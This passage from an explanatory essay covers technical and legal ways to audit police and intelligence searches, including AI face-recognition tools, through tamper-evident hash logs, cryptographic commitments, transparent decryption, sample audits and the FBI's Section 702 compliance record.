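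Police and gendarmes had suspended BriefCam after the story. In June 2025, a limited number of police units were using it again, while the gendarmerie had declared the software but not reinstalled it. The ban on facial recognition remained, and BriefCam had removed the function from the versions it sells in France. Removing the function probably does more to prevent another face search than the formal reminder, which officers can ignore.

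## Tamper-evident logs and sample audits

Inspectors may arrive too late to examine a log, as the CNIL's inspectors did with BriefCam at the gendarmerie. An agency that keeps its own log can also edit it before an inspection. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect whether an entry has been changed or deleted. The agency can keep the searches secret and publish only a short code that depends on all of them.

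### A hash tree over eight searches

The code comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

Suppose a police department runs eight face searches in a day and hashes each record. It combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four new ones, then repeats the process to get two, and then one. The hashes form a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The department publishes the root that evening.

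Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this table uses a toy rule with two-digit numbers. For each pair, the rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The first pair, 14 and 83, gives 42 + 581 = 623, so the number above them is 23.

| Level | Original log | After someone changes record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight records | 14, 83, 27, 62, 91, 35, 46, 72 | 14, 83, **51**, 62, 91, 35, 46, 72 |
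| Four pairs | 23, 15, 18, 42 | 23, **87**, 18, 42 |
| Two halves | 74, 48 | **78**, 48 |
| Root | 58 | **70** |

If an officer later changes the name in record 3, its hash changes from 27 to 51, and every number above it changes too. Anyone who kept the published root of 58 can tell that the log has changed. With the toy rule, the officer could alter a second record to bring the root back to 58. A real hash function such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values, makes this infeasible.

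Suppose a judge wants to know whether record 3 was in the log that evening. The department shows the judge the record and three other numbers: 62, 23 and 48. The judge hashes the record to get 27, then combines 27 with 62 to get 15. Combining 23 with 15 gives 74, and combining 74 with 48 gives 58, the published root. The judge learns nothing about what the other seven records contain.

Each extra hash doubles the size of the log a proof can cover. Three hashes are enough for eight records, and about 20 are enough for a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

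The department can use a similarly short proof to show that tomorrow's log contains all of today's entries unchanged, as Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) explain in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols*. It must also show everyone the same root, and observers need to compare the roots they receive to check this. Otherwise the department could keep one log for the regulator and another for the public.

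Outsiders could detect the change to San Jose's Flock log only because they had copies from before and after it. If the earlier log's root hash had been published, someone with only the later copy could have detected the change, but not its cause.

### Proving that a secret search had permission

A plain hash can reveal what a record contains. Someone who suspects that police searched for a particular licence plate can hash the likely record and see whether the result matches. The department can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

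This produces a cryptographic commitment, which *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares to a lockbox. Nobody can read or change the message inside, but whoever has the key can later open the box in front of others.

A commitment can prove that a record existed, but not that the search was lawful. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that addresses this problem for US court orders demanding customer data from technology companies. Courts often seal these orders and then forget to unseal them.

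In this system, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public log, along with the date when the seal expires. The police agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge argument that the request matches the order. Such an argument shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. For example, the public could learn that the request and the order contain the same email address without learning the address. The company then posts a similar argument that it handed over only the data the order covered.

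The system depends on courts following the rules, but it is designed for agencies and companies that may cheat. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, no judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid argument. But a dishonest agency and company could agree to post nothing.

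Courts could also publish national totals without showing one another their figures. Each judge would split a figure into twelve shares and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. The twelve courts could calculate the total together, but even eleven of them pooling their shares would learn nothing about any judge's figure.

A city could adapt the system to a ban with exceptions. In Austin, for example, the city manager could post a commitment to each emergency approval, and the police could prove that every logged search matched one. That would prove that the manager had approved each search, but not that anyone was in danger.

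Intelligence agencies pose a harder problem because the rule itself may be secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed using similar cryptography for this case.

### Data that nobody can unlock quietly

Frankle and colleagues' system detects when an agency logs a request without permission. Transparent decryption instead aims to stop an agency from reading data without logging a request. Cheval and colleagues describe a basic version of this approach.

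The data is encrypted, and several trustees each hold a share of the key. The trustees are simple automatic programs, which reputable charities could run. To read a file, an investigator must first record a request in a tamper-evident log. Each trustee checks that the request is in the log and that nobody has altered earlier entries, then uses its share to help decrypt the file.

Cheval and colleagues used software to prove that the design works as intended. If someone else learns the contents of a file, the person who encrypted it will find the request in the log. If that person can't access the log or its proofs fail verification, they should assume someone has read the file.

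The guarantee depends on the trustees. If any three of five can unlock a file, three dishonest trustees can unlock it secretly, and a lawful search can be blocked if three break down. The log also can't record what an investigator does with a file after opening it, so an officer could still email the contents to a federal agent, as Flock users can.

Police would object to letting suspects watch the log, since a suspect who saw a request could flee. A city could let a regulator see entries immediately and tell the people concerned later. The city would also have to adapt the design to face searches, which compare one picture with a whole collection. For example, the software might return encrypted names and require the detective to log a request to read them.

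### Who uses such systems

The best-known working example of a tamper-evident log is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Browsers can reject a certificate that is not in a log. If a company issues bad certificates, browser makers can stop trusting it. In *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, Hicks (2022) expects that this would quickly put the company out of business.

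Browser makers are independent of the certificate companies and can punish them without going to court. A police log would need someone with comparable power over the police. Hicks's later survey of such logs, *SoK* (2023), cites research finding that English councils became less accountable when the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish data.

No police force or intelligence agency is publicly known to use zero-knowledge arguments or transparent decryption to control its AI searches. Frankle and colleagues showed that their methods could scale to the roughly 900 federal judges. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose work inspired the project, told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped courts would embrace the idea once "this proof of concept becomes reality". Cheval and colleagues mention one company that has begun building products based on transparent decryption.

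### How ordinary transparency reports perform

Governments usually publish totals instead. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, tested how well this works. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records from phone companies, banks and others, usually with an order to keep the demand secret. Congress requires the government to publish yearly totals. Companies may report how many letters they receive, but only in bands of 250, 500 or 1,000. A company that reports "0 to 249" may have received anywhere from none to 249.

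Companies can publish a letter after the secrecy order ends. Of all the letters issued from 2015 to 2020, they published 0.3%.

Two official reports count the requests for information in these letters, and their totals should match. For 2021, one report gave 31,825 and the other 39,214, which was 23% too high. The 2019 totals also differed because someone had typed 19,601 instead of 19,061 in one category. Bellon and colleagues found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either error. After they reported the errors, the government corrected the 2019 figure and promised to correct the 2021 figure.

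They also found that the file numbers on published letters rose faster than the official count of letters. The FBI may have numbered some letters and then withdrawn them, but the government did not comment. Consecutive numbers are a crude tamper-evident log, because a gap shows that something is missing.

The government's transparency officials blamed a staff shortage, vague definitions and a tracking system that was not designed for counting. Cryptography would not fix the definitions, but if each letter had its own cryptographic commitment, outsiders could at least count the commitments and compare the result with the official total.

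### How many searches to check

An auditor with a complete log still has to decide how many searches to read. Suppose a department has run 10,000 searches, 20 of them improper, and the auditor checks 500 at random. Each improper search has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.95^20, or 36%, so the auditor has a 64% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, the auditor must check about 1,390 searches.

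This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search. That is unlikely, because some officers type "INV" as their reason for searching. The last column shows the result if the auditor recognises only half of the improper searches.

| Improper searches among 10,000 | Searches checked | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 64% | 40% |
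| 20 | 1,390 | 95% | 76% |
| 20 | 2,780 | Over 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 500 | 23% | 12% |
| 1 | 500 | 5% | 2.5% |

An auditor who recognises only half of the improper searches must check twice as many searches to get the same result. If officers give every improper search a false but believable reason, even reading the whole log won't help. The auditor would have to compare the searches with case files.

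Even if the auditor recognises every improper search and finds none in a sample of 500, the full log could still easily contain 50. Random checks therefore detect widespread misuse well but are likely to miss a few serious abuses, such as searches for a mayor's political opponent. An auditor can improve the chance of finding them by checking all searches for politicians and journalists, and by reading an officer's other searches after finding an improper one.

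Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its sample sizes on the probability of finding at least one defective item, according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

### The FBI's audited searches

The FBI's searches of intercepted messages are a useful real-world example, although they don't involve a restricted AI tool. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. FBI staff can search those messages for Americans, subject to conditions. After years of abuses, including searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, a 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search the FBI labels as being about an American.

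In the first year, the auditors found that 127 of about 9,089 such searches broke the rules, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Many of these involved typing errors or missing approvals, but in the 18 most worrying cases, staff lacked enough facts to justify the search. A random check of 500 searches would have had about a 36% chance of missing all 18.

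The FBI decides which searches to label as about Americans, so a wrong label can keep a search out of the full audit. The Justice Department therefore also checked a random sample of 498 other searches. Four broke the rules, and two of those were mislabeled searches about Americans.

### Searches outside the log

The main weakness of any log is that it omits searches made elsewhere. An officer can ask another agency to run a search, or run a downloaded model on a separate computer. The log at the officer's own agency will still pass every mathematical test, even though those searches are missing from it.

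The FBI had this problem while its audits were going well. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff were using an "advanced filter function". After calling up a foreign target's messages, staff could pick from a list of people who had been in contact with the target, including Americans, and read those people's messages. The FBI did not treat use of the filter as a search, so it did not count it, and the Justice Department did not audit it. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that staff probably did not get the required approvals or record their reasons.

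The FBI disabled the function in early 2025. Nobody has said publicly when staff began using it, so the time from first use to exposure is unknown. The Justice Department confirmed the problem to the surveillance court but said it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches were lawful.

The official figure of 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024 is therefore too low by an unknown amount. A government fact sheet from March 2026, *Section 702 By the Numbers*, gave the FBI a compliance rate of 98.9%, but that rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as being about Americans.

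The same month, the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts read Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to *Senators* (2026), an article based on reporting by WIRED. The ruling is still secret, and the privacy group EPIC sued for its release on 24 November. Section 702 lapsed in June, as Masnick and Cushing noted in *backdoor searches*, but the court's order keeps the programme running.

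### Making the log hard to avoid

An agency can reduce unlogged searches by having its software block each search until the officer has filled in the log. Since September 2023, FBI staff have had to type a justification before searching for an American. They must now also enter the name of the official who approved the search. The court had doubted the value of an earlier version that let staff choose a reason from a menu.

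Such controls seem to help. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches from large batches run between 2019 and 2021. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch, and auditors have since found two batches that failed the legal standard. The FBI made several other changes in those years, so the approval rule may not explain all of the improvement.

These controls can also delay or discourage necessary searches. Some FBI staff told the inspector general that approval for politically sensitive searches could take weeks or months, and others worried that colleagues were avoiding searches they ought to run. The 2024 law lets staff skip advance approval when someone's life is in danger. A police system would need a similar exception, with an automatic log entry so that auditors could check every emergency search afterwards.

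The FBI had built the controls into its ordinary search tools, so they did not apply to the filter function, which accessed the same messages another way. Transparent decryption would attach the control to the data itself, so any new tool would need the trustees' help to read the data.

Encrypting records and logging each decryption could also limit what an officer can do with a downloaded model. Face recognition software, for example, is of little use without a collection of named faces. If a department encrypted its arrest photos and logged every decryption, an officer could not search them on a private computer without leaving a log entry. But the officer could still use photos copied from the web, or arrest photos that someone had already unlocked.

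Detecting proxy searches, which one agency runs for another, requires a record from outside the agency that asked for the search. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges check the log before police use the data as evidence. A judge who applied this to face searches could ask for the log entry for the search that produced a suspect's name, even if another force ran it. This check would not cover searches that never lead to a trial.

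Auditors could also start with solved cases instead of log entries. They could randomly select cases in which police had a picture of an unknown suspect and later a name, then ask how police got the name. If the case file doesn't explain it and the log has no matching entry, the auditor has reason to question the detective. In New Orleans, such a check might have found arrests that followed Project NOLA's alerts.
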